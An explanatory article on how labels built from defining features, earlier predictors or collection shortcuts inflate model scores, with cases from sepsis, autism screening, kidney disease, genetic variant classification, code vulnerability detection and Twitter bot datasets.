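A comparison from emergency medicine shows that the AUC is a poor guide to the quality of a label. In *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders on performance*, Chaganti, Singh and colleagues (2025) applied two rules for identifying sepsis, Sepsis-3 and Adult Sepsis Event, to the records of 96,992 patients admitted through an emergency department. Adult Sepsis Event came from a project that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention funded to track sepsis in hospital records. It requires at least four days of antibiotics, unless the patient dies or leaves sooner, and a more marked sign of organ failure than Sepsis-3 does, such as a doubling of creatinine or the start of mechanical ventilation.

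Of 10,175 patients with sepsis under Sepsis-3, only 5,308 (52%) also had it under Adult Sepsis Event. The other 4,867 were more likely to have long-standing kidney, liver or clotting disorders, or bleeding. These conditions raise the SOFA score even without an infection. Many patients also had a culture and a short course of antibiotics, which satisfies Sepsis-3 but not the stricter Adult Sepsis Event. A short course may mean that doctors looked for an infection and found none.

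Chaganti and colleagues trained one set of models on each label. Both sets had an AUC of 0.88, and at 80% specificity their sensitivities were 80.5% and 80.9%. These figures don't show which rule came closer to identifying sepsis, or even that the rules disagreed. The models' task was also easier than the one doctors face, because the researchers excluded more than 11,000 patients who did not meet the rule but had a billing code for sepsis or a positive culture.

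The models received some of the blood tests that the rules use, but not the antibiotic and culture orders, so they could not reproduce either rule completely. Creatinine and platelet count, both part of SOFA, were among the three most influential inputs to the Sepsis-3 models. In the Adult Sepsis Event models, the top three were calcium, glucose and bicarbonate, none of which appears in that rule. The difference makes sense because SOFA assigns points based on the level of creatinine, while the Adult Sepsis Event criterion is based on a large change in it, and the models received only one typical value for the first day.

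This reliance on creatinine led to more false alarms among patients with chronic kidney disease, whose creatinine is always high. On patients about whom the two rules agreed, the Sepsis-3 models had an overall specificity of 80%. Among those with kidney disease it was 46%, so the models flagged more than half of the kidney patients who did not have sepsis under either rule. The models trained on Adult Sepsis Event had a specificity of 60% among patients with kidney disease.

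Combining the two labels raised the AUC to 0.90, but specificity among the kidney patients was only 48%. The models with the highest overall AUC were therefore worse for this group than models with a lower AUC. A hospital with many kidney patients would have reason to prefer the models with the lower AUC.

The model's usefulness also depends on whether a warning would reach doctors before they had started treatment. Its inputs were median values over the first 24 hours, and Chaganti and colleagues acknowledge that staff may already have suspected sepsis in some patients. In an additional analysis, the model identified 88% of the patients for whom staff ordered a culture late, which suggests that it could sometimes have alerted staff sooner.

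Old records cannot show whether doctors would have acted on the alert or what problems the false alarms would have caused. With the combined labels, only 36% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis. A stricter test would count only warnings issued before the first order for antibiotics or a culture. Those orders are half of the definition, so later warnings may only repeat what doctors have already decided.

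### The autism audit

The problem is greater in the autism data because the model can receive everything that went into the label. Ben Ammar and Karamti merged 1,054 toddler records from the Q-CHAT-10 questionnaire with 6,075 records from AQ-10, a similar questionnaire for older children, adolescents and adults. Earlier studies had reported accuracies above 95% on these datasets. To find out why these were so high, they tested 16 models on the 7,129 records with up to three sets of inputs. The demographic inputs were age, sex, jaundice at birth and a family history of autism. The table shows the results of the best model in each case.

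| Inputs | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total score, ten answers and demographics | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Ten answers and demographics | 0.946 | 0.855 |
| Demographics only | 0.766 | 0.523 |

The perfect result for the toddlers is easy to explain, because their label is positive exactly when the score exceeds 3. For the older group, Ben Ammar and Karamti tested a cut-off of 6. Nobody below it had a positive label, but 1,076 of the 2,880 people at or above it had a negative one. They describe the rule as approximate, but their benchmark suggests that it is exact with a different cut-off, because several models given the score predicted the labels of both groups with virtually no errors. A cut-off of 7 would account for all 1,076 exceptions if those people scored exactly 6.

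The fall to 0.946 is harder to explain. If the ten answers add up to the score, removing the score takes away no information. The rule is more complicated in the merged table, which puts two questionnaires with different questions and cut-offs under the same ten column names, but the age group shows which questionnaire applies, and several thousand records should be enough to learn a sum. Perhaps the answers and scores do not match in some of the AQ-10 records. Ben Ammar and Karamti tabulated the scores against the labels, but not the answers against the scores.

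Models given only demographics could not reconstruct the questionnaire score. Their best AUC, 0.766, overstates the link between demographics and autistic traits because part of it comes from merging two datasets. In the toddler dataset 69% of the labels are positive, compared with 30% in the other. Age identifies a record's dataset almost perfectly, so a model can score higher by using age to separate the two.

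A program using only age group could rank every toddler above every older person, and rank people within each group equally. In the two datasets, toddlers make up 728 of the 2,532 positive records (28.8%) and 326 of the 4,597 negative ones (7.1%). With ties counting half, the program's AUC would be 0.5 + (0.288 − 0.071)/2, or about 0.61.

Ben Ammar and Karamti checked the effect by running the models on each dataset separately. The best AUC was 0.615 for the toddlers and 0.733 for the older group, both lower than the merged figure. When they kept the merged data but removed age and age group, the AUC fell to 0.536, close to chance. Sex, jaundice and family history therefore contributed very little. The AUC of 0.733 may also depend on age, since that dataset combines children, adolescents and adults, whose rates of positive labels may differ.

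More powerful models did not help. On demographics alone, the best conventional model, the best neural network and the best of four simple look-up procedures scored within 0.04 of each other. The audit's conclusion that the inputs limited performance is convincing for this label, because the models lacked the answers that determine it and demographics are a poor substitute. The result doesn't show how well a model could recognize autism if it were trained on diagnoses and richer information, such as videos of behavior.

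A model that copies the questionnaire may still be useful, since the questionnaire is. Ben Ammar and Karamti cite the questionnaire's original validation study, which found a sensitivity of about 91% and a specificity of about 89%, and an estimate that 1 in 36 children is autistic. If these figures held for the general population, about 28 of every 1,000 toddlers would be autistic. The questionnaire would flag about 25 of them, along with 107 children who are not autistic. A model with a perfect score on the public data would produce the same 107 false positives, and only about one in five of the children it flagged would be autistic.

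That is acceptable for a screening test, which is used to decide who should see a specialist, but it is far from a diagnosis. To avoid confusing the two, some researchers cited by Ben Ammar and Karamti have recently trained models on questionnaire answers and then tested them against clinicians' diagnoses in a separate group of children. Those diagnoses are the independent reference labels that the public datasets lack.

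### Kidney disease and physical function

The practice remains common in research on chronic kidney disease. Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 169 studies published since 2021 in *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*. Of these, 122 (72%) identified disease that was already present when the measurements were taken, although researchers in the field often describe their work as prediction. Only 46 clearly forecast a later outcome, such as the onset of the disease or the need for dialysis.

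Doctors diagnose and grade chronic kidney disease mainly from creatinine and from the protein albumin in urine. Many of the 122 studies gave their models laboratory values that help define or stage the disease. Suleiman and colleagues accept that such a model may be useful for automatic classification, but say a high score doesn't show that it can predict the disease early. The official definition also requires an abnormality to last at least three months, so measurements from a single day cannot establish the diagnosis.

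Repeated use of the same data makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Sixty of the studies used one public dataset of 400 cases, and none of them forecast a later outcome. Several reported accuracies at or near 100%, but any mistakes in the dataset's labels would also be in the test data of all sixty. Results from other hospitals were usually weaker. One model that forecast the progression of the disease had an AUC of 0.93 where its developers built it and 0.85 elsewhere.

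The review does not count how many studies used defining features or claim that every study had leakage. Poor reporting would make such a count difficult. The review rated the handling of inputs as unclear in 168 of the 169 studies, partly because the papers did not report when the measurements were made.

Some researchers now design their studies to avoid the problem. In *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Functional Deficit from Anthropometric and Cardiometabolic Biomarkers*, Mondaca Urrutia, Yáñez-Sepúlveda and colleagues (2026) tried to identify middle-aged and older people in Mexico with poor physical function. Their label was positive if a person walked slower than 0.8 meters per second, had a weak grip, or could not stand on one leg for ten seconds. They excluded all three tests from the inputs, so the models used only age, sex, body measurements, blood pressure and blood tests from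 1,961 people.

Their best model had an AUC of 0.751. The researchers argue that many published AUCs of 0.95 to 1.00 for frailty, a related condition, are that high because walking speed, grip or balance appears in both the inputs and the definition. They infer this from the design of those studies and did not rerun them, but the explanation fits the results for the liver score and the autism questionnaires.

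Leaving out the defining features suits this task better than it would suit sepsis, because the goal is to find people who may need the physical tests. Someone who has already timed a person's walk can tell whether it was slow without a model.

The design also let the researchers see what each group of inputs contributed. Age and sex alone gave an AUC of 0.734. Adding body measurements such as height, weight and waist size raised it to 0.750, but blood pressure and blood tests added nothing measurable. If the inputs had included walking speed, the model could have scored far higher, and the researchers might not have noticed that a clinic using it for screening could skip the blood tests.

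## What happens when the rule already uses an earlier model's predictions?

In genetics, a labeling rule can count a computer program's prediction as evidence. When a laboratory finds an unusual change in a patient's DNA, it decides whether the change causes disease by weighing family history, population data, experiments, and a program's prediction of whether the change is harmful. Researchers later use the laboratory's decision to test such programs, including the one whose prediction the laboratory used.

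Most of these programs, called predictors here, deal with missense variants. A gene encodes a protein as a chain of amino acids, and a missense variant replaces one amino acid with another. Some replacements disable the protein and others make no difference. ClinVar, a public archive that opened in 2013, collects verdicts on variants, mainly from genetic testing laboratories. It has become the standard ground truth for predictors, according to *From conservation scores to language models* (Bulloni, Vescio and colleagues, 2026). But around 90% of its missense variants are labeled "uncertain significance" (Chen, Fayer and colleagues, 2026, *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors*). Doctors can't base treatment on variants with that label.

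### How evidence becomes a label

Laboratories follow guidelines from 2015, known as ACMG/AMP after the two professional bodies that wrote them, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics and its partner, the Association for Molecular Pathology. The guidelines give each kind of evidence a code and a strength. Many laboratories now turn the strengths into points: 1 for supporting evidence, 2 for moderate, 4 for strong and 8 for very strong, with a minus sign if the evidence suggests that the variant is harmless. They add up the points and read off the class. *Genetic determinants of testicular sperm extraction outcomes* gives these cut-offs:

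| Total points | Class |
|---|---|
| 10 or more | Pathogenic (disease-causing) |
| 6 to 9 | Likely pathogenic |
| 0 to 5 | Uncertain significance |
| −1 to −6 | Likely benign |
| −7 or less | Benign |

The cut-offs for harmless variants differ between sources. In *Precision screening facilitates clinical classification of BRCA2-PALB2 binding variants*, "likely benign" starts at −2, and in slides by Laner (2026), "benign" starts at −4. All three sources use cut-offs of 6 and 10 for harmful variants. *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification* (Biesecker, Rehm and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new version of the standards will also use points. The new version is still a draft, and ClinGen's *SVCv4 Pilot Calculator* carries a warning against clinical use.

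Predictors enter through two codes, PP3 for a prediction of harm and BP4 for a prediction of harmlessness. Under the 2015 guidelines each code counted only as supporting evidence, and only if several predictors agreed. Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues (2022), in *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations*, proposed using one predictor and giving it more weight when its score is extreme. They compared 13 predictors with the ClinVar labels of 11,834 variants. For each score s, they estimated how much more common it is among harmful variants than among harmless ones:

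LR(s) = P(s | harmful) / P(s | harmless).

The further this likelihood ratio is from 1, the more points the score earns. REVEL, a predictor that combines the scores of several others, has these thresholds:

| REVEL score | Points |
|---|---|
| 0.932 or more | +4 |
| 0.773 to 0.932 | +2 |
| 0.644 to 0.773 | +1 |
| Between 0.290 and 0.644 | 0 |
| 0.183 to 0.290 | −1 |
| 0.016 to 0.183 | −2 |
| 0.016 or less | −4 |

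Pejaver and colleagues estimated that 4.41% of rare missense variants in disease genes are harmful. At that base rate, each point multiplies the odds of harm by about 2.4, so five points give a 79% probability of harm and six give 90%, the minimum for "likely pathogenic".

### A variant that one point reclassifies

People who inherit two faulty copies of the gene CYP1B1 can develop glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, in their first two years of life. In *Determining the Quality of Functional Evidence for Coding Variants in CYP1B1*, Burdon, Hadler and colleagues (2026) list the evidence that an expert panel used to classify variants of this gene. One of them, Arg117Pro, replaces the amino acid arginine with proline at position 117 of the protein:

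| Evidence | Code | Points |
|---|---|---|
| A patient's other copy of the gene is also faulty | PM3 | 2 |
| Another change at the same position is harmful | PM5 | 2 |
| The variant is absent or very rare in the general population | PM2 | 1 |
| A predictor scores the variant as harmful | PP3 | 1 |
| Total | | 6 |

The total makes Arg117Pro likely pathogenic. Without the predictor's point, it would have 5 points and be classified as uncertain. The panel classified 17 missense variants on its list as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, and all 17 have points from PP3. Subtracting those points would move four of them to "uncertain" and two from "pathogenic" to "likely pathogenic".

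Adding points this way assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. But predictors often learn which positions in a protein matter, and codes such as PM5 also give points for this. Pejaver and colleagues warn about this double counting and recommend a limit of 4 points for PP3 combined with PM1, the code for variants in a critical region of the protein. They set no such limit for PM5, so the 90% probability for Arg117Pro may be somewhat too high.

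### Why the predictor's test score rises

The predictor's output is now one of the label's defining features, which makes this incorporation bias in the strict sense.

Suppose a benchmark tests a predictor that correctly classifies 80% of harmful variants and 80% of harmless ones. Other evidence is enough to label 600 variants, half of them harmful, and the predictor matches 480 of those labels. Another 200 variants have five points from other evidence, and 150 of them are harmful. The predictor flags 120 of the 150 harmful variants and 10 of the 50 harmless ones. Each flag adds one point, which makes all 130 flagged variants "likely pathogenic". The other 70 stay uncertain, so the benchmark leaves them out.

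The predictor agrees with all 130 new labels, including the 10 wrong ones. Its measured accuracy is therefore 610 out of 730, or 84%, although it classifies only 80% of the 800 variants correctly. A second predictor that also classifies 80% correctly, but whose errors are independent of the first's, would agree with about 98 of the 130 labels and score 79% on the benchmark, about four points lower.

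The effect can also compound. In this example the predictor's true likelihood ratio is 4.0, but the estimate from the benchmark labels is 4.3. If laboratories recalibrate the predictor on those labels, they may give it more points, and it will then influence more labels.

Older mistakes can persist in the same way. Laboratories often used another predictor, CADD, and took its developers' suggested cut-off of 20 as a sign of harm. Pejaver and colleagues found that a score of 20 is moderate evidence that a variant is harmless. Where the cut-off changed a variant's classification, ClinVar may now contain the error as a label, and a test on that label would count CADD's mistake as correct.

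Predictors that laboratories never consulted can also have an advantage on these labels. Bulloni and colleagues reviewed 174 tools and found that about 30% take as input at least one score from a predictor trained on clinical labels. MetaRNN, for instance, combines 16 predictors, including REVEL. If a laboratory used REVEL's score to assign a label, MetaRNN has an advantage in predicting that label.

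### Two better-known kinds of circularity

Geneticists usually mean something else by "circularity". *Variant effect predictor correlation with functional assays is reflective of clinical classification* (Livesey and Marsh, 2025) describes two types. In type 1, a predictor is tested on some of the same variants it was trained on. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Performance of Prediction Algorithms* found that seven predictors all scored notably higher when the test included variants from their training data, and that their ranking changed.

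Type 2 circularity occurs when training and test data contain different variants of the same gene. If nearly all the known variants of a gene are harmful, a predictor can score well by calling every variant of that gene harmful. *Computational approaches for predicting variant impact* gives the example of FatHMM's weighted version, which raised or lowered a variant's score according to the share of harmful variants in the same protein family. It did extremely well on two datasets and much worse on a third.

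Researchers can prevent both types by separating the training data from the test data, by variant and by gene. This separation does not help when the predictor has influenced the test labels. AlphaMissense, a predictor from Google DeepMind, did not train on clinical labels, so neither type should affect it much. But researchers have since calibrated its scores for PP3 and BP4. Once laboratories use the calibrated scores, new ClinVar labels will depend partly on AlphaMissense, even for variants and genes absent from its training data.

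### The CAGI 6 assessment

The Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation (CAGI) is a recurring contest in which teams submit predictions before the answers are known. *Critical assessment of missense variant effect predictors on disease-relevant variant data* (Rastogi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compared 60 predictors for the sixth round, using 6,103 pathogenic and 4,353 benign variants. All the labels appeared between November 2021 and April 2023, after submissions closed. The researchers also removed variants classified in earlier databases, which deals with most type 1 circularity.

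ClinPred and MetaRNN had the best AUC, 0.92. Both use a variant's frequency in the population as an input. Frequency also helps determine the labels, because the guidelines treat a variant as benign if it is too common to cause a rare disease. The test data excluded the most common variants, but the remaining benign ones were still more frequent than the pathogenic ones. When the test included only very rare benign variants, ClinPred and MetaRNN lost much of their lead, though they still beat most other predictors. AlphaMissense and VARITY_R, which do not use frequency directly, had an AUC of 0.88.

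A program that used only the gene a variant was in, and so gave every variant of that gene the same score, reached 0.74. This shows how far type 2 circularity could raise a score, although some genes do tolerate changes better than others. On a smaller set with equal numbers of pathogenic and benign variants per gene, many predictors trained on clinical labels did worse, but those not trained on such labels did not.

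Rastogi and colleagues warn that the predictors may have influenced the newest labels, which would inflate the scores of those predictors and related ones. The risk was probably modest in this round. Most of the labels date from before November 2022, when Pejaver and colleagues published their recommendations. Until then, software could contribute only supporting evidence. The assessment also left out the "likely" classes, so a borderline case like Arg117Pro would not have counted. The risk would be greater in a test on labels from later years.

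Two other comparisons are consistent with the warning but do not confirm it. Every predictor scored higher when the pathogenic variants came from ClinVar than when they came from the Human Gene Mutation Database, which collects variants from research papers and does not apply the guidelines systematically. This would be expected if predictors influenced the ClinVar labels, but it could also be because the other database contains more false reports of harm. Nearly all predictors also did better on variants whose ClinVar label had at least two stars, meaning that several laboratories agreed. Those labels may be more accurate, or the laboratories may have agreed partly because they used the same software. There were only 47 such variants, too few to show which explanation is right.

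### Tests that do without clinical labels

Predictors can also be tested against laboratory measurements, which no predictor helped to create. In deep mutational scanning, researchers make thousands of versions of a protein, each with one amino acid changed, and measure how well each version works. Livesey and Marsh used such data to compare 97 predictors on 207,460 variants of 36 human proteins. They left out variants found in ClinVar or in gnomAD, a large population database. For each protein, they calculated the rank correlation between a predictor's scores and the measurements. Comparing scores only within the same protein also prevents type 2 circularity.

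Predictors that had never used human clinical or population data had the highest correlation for 20 of the 36 proteins. Those trained on clinical labels came first for only 7, although they made up 53 of the 97 predictors. AlphaMissense and CPT-1 were the most consistent, though CPT-1 draws partly on data from other such experiments. Among predictors without clinical training, those that matched the experiments well also tended to match clinical labels well, which suggests that their clinical scores reflect real ability.

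Experiments are not a perfect reference either, because an experiment may measure a function of the protein that has little to do with the disease. The best predictor's correlation with the experiments averaged 0.58 and was only about 0.3 for some proteins, which could reflect problems with either the predictors or the experiments. When a protein had several sets of measurements, Livesey and Marsh chose the one that agreed best with the predictors overall. That probably raises the correlations a little, though it shouldn't favor any one predictor much. Experiments can also disagree with each other. The CYP1B1 panel found that three laboratories' results for one benign variant spanned the full range of a protein stability test.

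Predictors can also be tested against measurements of people. *Benchmarking computational variant effect predictors by their ability to infer human traits* (Tabet, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 predictors by how well their scores for rare variants matched traits such as blood cholesterol. Across 140 gene-trait pairs in UK Biobank, a health study of British volunteers, AlphaMissense was best, or statistically tied for best, in 132. In All of Us, a similar American study, AlphaMissense and REVEL were each best or tied in 110 of 116 pairs.

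A person's cholesterol level does not depend on a predictor's score for a variant. The choice of gene-trait pairs is less independent, because the pairs came from earlier studies that used some predictors to select variants. However, most of the top performers, including AlphaMissense, were not used in those studies. REVEL's result in All of Us is also good evidence that its success on ClinVar is not due only to its influence on the labels there.

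### How large is the inflation?

No study appears to have measured how much this loop raises a predictor's score. Researchers can't calculate it from the assay and trait benchmarks, because those report correlations and other measures that can't simply be subtracted from an AUC on ClinVar. To measure it directly, researchers could classify the same variants with and without PP3 and BP4, then test the predictor on both sets of labels.

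Some researchers have measured how much the software influences labels. At a children's hospital in Toronto, Dubé, Kim and colleagues examined missense variants from seven groups of patients (*Reclassification of missense variant pathogenicity using ClinGen recommendations*, 2026). The laboratory had used PP3 or BP4 for 48% to 58% of the variants, depending on the group. Applying the newer, stronger thresholds reclassified a median of 5% of the uncertain variants. Removing the two codes from the original classifications gave an average reclassification rate of about 6%. Dubé and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis in which software contributed to the final class of about 16% of variants.

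These figures suggest the inflation is limited, at least on average. If a predictor decided 16% of the labels in a benchmark and would otherwise have agreed with 80% of those, the loop would add about 3 percentage points to its accuracy. That could still change a ranking, since several leading predictors in CAGI 6 had AUCs within a few hundredths of each other. The effect could be much larger in a benchmark of mostly borderline variants.

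The CYP1B1 list allows a very small version of the direct test. Of its 17 harmful missense variants, 13 would keep a harmful label without PP3, and the predictor had scored all 13 as harmful. Its success on this list therefore does not depend on the labels it helped to create. It was wrong about Tyr81Asn, giving two points toward harm to a variant that the panel classified as likely benign. The list covers one gene and has too few benign variants to estimate the predictor's specificity.

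*Beyond the Black Box* (Brusgaard, 2026) compares two models on variants in ACVRL1, a gene linked to an inherited disorder of the blood vessels. One model used REVEL, CADD and other existing predictors, along with population frequency. The other used only protein structure and evolutionary conservation, meaning how little a position has changed across species. To restrict the test to better-supported labels, Brusgaard then refitted both models on the 117 variants whose labels had either two stars or a matching laboratory result.

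| Model | AUC, all 311 labels | AUC, 117 better-supported labels |
|---|---|---|
| With existing predictors | 0.979 | 0.995 |
| Structure and conservation only | 0.954 | 0.930 |

The first model's AUC rose on the stricter set, when it should have fallen if weak labels had been inflating it. This is only weak evidence against inflation, because just nine of the 117 variants were benign, and a change in the ranking of one or two of them could move the AUC noticeably. Two-star labels can also depend on PP3, since laboratories that agree on a label may have used it.

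Chen and colleagues addressed a different problem. The same REVEL score can mean different things in different genes, so they set separate thresholds for 132 genes and grouped similar protein regions to cover another 2,637. For MSH2, a cancer gene, the share of known variants that received evidence in the right direction rose from 53% to 93%. But the known variants came from ClinVar, and matching its labels better helps only as far as those labels are independent of the predictors. *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence* describes a predictor based on laboratory data, but its PP3 and BP4 thresholds also come from ClinVar labels.

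### Good evidence for a patient can spoil a test

Clinical geneticists have a reasonable argument for counting predictions as evidence. A doctor wants the most accurate verdict on a patient's variant, and ignoring a useful predictor would make it less accurate. For most variants, a prediction is often the only evidence available, as Chen and colleagues point out. PP3 gives at most 4 points, so a predictor cannot make a variant likely pathogenic without other evidence. Strong predictions of harm are also uncommon. *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* examined the genomes of 300 people with rare diseases and found a median of one variant per person that earned the full 4 points.

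The reply is less convincing for harmless variants. Pejaver and colleagues suggest that moderate evidence from BP4 could be enough to label a variant "likely benign" without other evidence. A REVEL score of 0.183 or less would then be enough for that label, and a benchmark that included such a variant would be testing REVEL against a label based entirely on REVEL's own score.

Using a predictor as one strand of evidence is justified in the clinic, but the resulting label is still unsuitable for testing that predictor. The CYP1B1 panel handled the same conflict well for laboratory experiments. To find out which experiments could distinguish harmful variants from harmless ones, it first classified the variants without any experimental evidence. Its labels kept PP3 and BP4, the codes for computational predictions, which was acceptable because the panel was not testing predictors. Someone testing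 predictors could use the same list and remove those two codes instead.

Most ClinVar users cannot make that subtraction reliably unless laboratories record which codes they applied. Rastogi and colleagues call such records essential for future tests, and Pejaver and colleagues also want laboratories to record the predictor's version and exact score. With those details, a laboratory could keep using the full total for its patients while researchers tested the predictor on a total that excludes the predictor's points. Some overlap would remain, because codes such as PM5 give points for properties that predictors also detect.

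## What do models learn from labels made by software and collection shortcuts?

A ClinVar label may be based partly on a predictor's score. In other fields, a program supplies the whole label, or the label records little more than where researchers found the example. Researchers have labeled computer code with warnings from older bug-finding tools, social media accounts according to how they collected the accounts, and X-ray images with a program that reads the accompanying reports. What a model learns from such labels depends largely on whether it receives the same information as the program or procedure that produced the labels.

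### Computer code labeled by static analyzers

A static analyzer is a program that searches source code for suspicious patterns without running it. For example, it may flag code that copies text into a block of memory without checking that the text will fit, a flaw attackers can exploit. An analyzer can check millions of lines, but it misses flaws its patterns do not cover and raises false alarms about safe code.

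*Automated software vulnerability detection with machine learning* (Harer, Kim and colleagues, 2018) used the Clang analyzer to label training data for neural networks. The researchers ran Clang on C and C++ code from the Debian operating system and the code-sharing site GitHub. They labeled a function (a named block of code that does one task) "buggy" if Clang raised at least one security-related warning and "good" if it raised none. Their best model had an AUC of 0.87. Clang had also labeled the test data, so this figure measures how well the model predicts Clang's warnings, not how well it finds flaws. The researchers acknowledged this and hoped to add other kinds of label later.

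Russell, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Vulnerability Detection in Source Code Using Deep Representation Learning*, added two more analyzers, Cppcheck and Flawfinder. Security researchers reviewed the 390 types of finding that the three tools can report and classed 149 as likely vulnerabilities. For instance, they included reading past the end of an array but not leaving part of a data structure unused. After removing duplicates, the team had about 1.27 million functions from Debian and GitHub, and between 6% and 7% of them were labeled vulnerable. The team had considered running the code to look for failures, but testing roughly 400 functions took nearly a day, so testing the whole dataset would have taken more than eight years.

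On test functions labeled by the analyzers, the best model had an AUC of 0.904. A simple model that counted how often each word appeared in a function, ignoring word order, reached 0.883. It relied on the function's length and complexity and on calls to commands that programmers often misuse, such as memcpy, which copies memory. Word counts can't show whether the programmer checked the size before copying, so much of the score seems to come from recognizing the kind of code that analyzers flag.

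Russell and colleagues also had some true labels, from SATE IV, a suite of short artificial programs that experts wrote to contain known flaws. One of their networks had an F1 of 0.84 on these programs, while the tools that had labeled its training data scored lower: Clang had 0.45, Flawfinder 0.37 and Cppcheck 0.05. But we can't tell from this comparison how a network trained only on the tools' warnings would have done, because the training data also included other SATE IV programs with their true labels, and the programs in the suite resemble one another.

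### An attempt to filter out false alarms

For *D2A* (2021), Zheng, Pujar and colleagues at IBM ran the analyzer Infer on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and had eight developers review the 166 security-related warnings. The developers confirmed 13, so a dataset that treated every warning as a vulnerability would have mislabeled 92% of them.

The team then looked for a low-effort way to pick out the real flaws. They ran Infer on a program just before and just after a programmer fixed a bug. If a warning disappeared, the fix had probably removed a real flaw. They rejected warnings that reappeared in a later version or were about code the fix had not touched. Across six projects, this left 18,653 positive labels among about 1.3 million distinct warnings.

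Reviewers checked 57 of the labels by hand and found 53% of them correct. Treating every warning in that sample as real would have been right 35% of the time, so the filter helped. Zheng and colleagues describe the gain as a rise from 7.8% to 53%, but the 7.8% comes from a different sample of 166 OpenSSL warnings. The 53% and 35% figures imply that only about 17 of the 41 positive labels in the sample of 57 were real flaws. The filter also can't recover flaws that Infer never reported.

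The team then trained models to sort real warnings from false ones, and the models removed over 70% of the false alarms in most tests. But the team used the filter's own labels to determine which alarms were false, so the evaluation was circular.

### Why detectors failed on real code

*Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) tested four published detectors on code from real projects. One test set came from Chromium and Debian, and the other from the video library FFmpeg and the hardware emulator QEMU. The detectors' F1 scores were on average 73% lower than the published figures. When the researchers retrained the detectors on the real code, the average drop was still 54%.

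Analyzer labels can explain only part of this, because only one of the four detectors, the network from Russell and colleagues, had a version trained on them. Its results were:

| Training labels | F1 on the original test | F1 on Chromium and Debian | F1 on FFmpeg and QEMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analyzers | 56.6% | 23.7% | 46.6% |
| Real security fixes | – | 15.2% | 45.6% |

After retraining on real security fixes, the scores fell slightly in one case and substantially in the other. They should have risen if the analyzer labels had been the main problem. One possible reason for the drop is that the real datasets were much smaller, with about 18,000 and 22,000 functions. The network also read code as a string of words, which makes it hard to follow a value from one line to another.

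Chakraborty and colleagues found other causes, including duplicate examples. Duplicates made up more than 60% of the examples in the mostly artificial datasets used for some of the published scores, so many of the test examples had also appeared in the training data. Duplication was a smaller problem in the analyzer-labeled data, where duplicates made up about 6% at most. The networks also relied on irrelevant features. For example, the network from Russell and colleagues correctly predicted that one function was vulnerable, but the lines that most influenced the prediction were unrelated to the flaw.

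F1 also depends on how common vulnerable code is, which makes scores from different datasets hard to compare. In the FFmpeg and QEMU data, 45% of the functions are labeled vulnerable, so a program that called every function vulnerable would have an F1 of about 62%, well above the scores of both versions of the network.

### Labels from security patches

Most training data for vulnerability detection now comes from security patches, according to *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026). A common rule labels a function vulnerable if a patch that fixed a vulnerability changed it. *Data and Context Matter* (2025), a study of how well detectors generalize, gives analyzer-labeled datasets only two stars out of five for quality. But the patch rule also mislabels many functions, because programmers often change tests and neighboring functions in the same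 patch.

A patch label depends on more than the function's code, unlike an analyzer's warning. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared three widely used datasets, BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul. Of 25,807 distinct functions labeled vulnerable, 2,707 also appeared with the opposite label. A model given only the function cannot match both labels.

Zhang and Chen then had AI agents test all 35,849 positive labels in the three datasets. For each one, an agent rebuilt the old program, tried to trigger the alleged flaw, and ran the same attack on the patched version. The agents confirmed 57% of the labels and corrected 19%. They left another 22% undecided, because failing to trigger a flaw does not prove that the code is safe. They could not properly test the rest.

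Five existing detectors all scored lower against the corrected labels, with F1 falling by 0.04 to 0.27 on BigVul and by 0.05 to 0.09 on DiverseVul. The detectors had probably scored higher on the original labels because they matched some that were wrong. But some of the fall may have occurred because correcting labels and removing undecided cases made positive labels rarer, which tends to lower F1.

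### Analyzers as judges of AI-written code

Researchers still use static analyzers to label test data, especially when testing whether language models write secure code. *The Language of Security* (2026), which studies how the wording of a request affects the code that models write, counts a piece of code as vulnerable if GitHub's analyzer, CodeQL, reports at least one known type of weakness.

Static analysis and actual attacks often give different results. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) compares static analysis with working exploits on 28,984 pieces of AI-written code that worked correctly. The results differed for 37% of the pieces. Static analysis missed 40% of the code that an exploit broke and flagged 27% of the code that resisted, though some of the flagged code may have had flaws that the exploit did not trigger. The choice of test also changed which methods of giving the model extra context looked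 best. Static analysis favored methods whose code "merely contains defensive patterns", so a developer who relied on it could choose code that only looks safe.

The choice of test tasks can hide this problem. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), the analyzer Semgrep flagged only 32% of the exploitable applications in the BaxBench benchmark. Analyzers flagged 80% to 94% of the insecure programs in another benchmark, RiskyPy. But RiskyPy's tasks were selected because analyzers flag their solutions, so the high figure is weak evidence of how often analyzers flag insecure code in general.

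An analyzer can still label a narrow list of known flaws well. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports a manual check of 40 CodeQL verdicts, which disagreed with three. The analysis used 41 rules, 12 of them written for the particular scenarios in the test. Forty cases are too few for a precise error rate, but they suggest that tailored rules can work much better than a general scan.

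### Bots on Twitter

Problems with datasets of social media bots often begin when the accounts are collected, before anyone labels them. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, examined public datasets of Twitter accounts labeled as human or automated. On cresci-2017, one of the most widely used, the best published model was a deep neural network with an almost perfect score. Hays and colleagues nearly matched it with a decision tree (a flowchart of yes/no questions) that had only one question, whether the account had tweeted the word "earthquake". The tree's accuracy was 0.98, compared with 0.76 for always answering "bot".

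The tree can use the word "earthquake" to identify humans because the dataset's makers took their human accounts from a project on detecting natural disasters. When someone tweeted about an earthquake, an automated account replied with a question, and a sensible answer showed that the person was human. The labels may well be correct for all of these accounts, but the word is a shortcut because it reflects how an account entered the dataset. The tree would therefore label anyone who never mentions earthquakes a bot.

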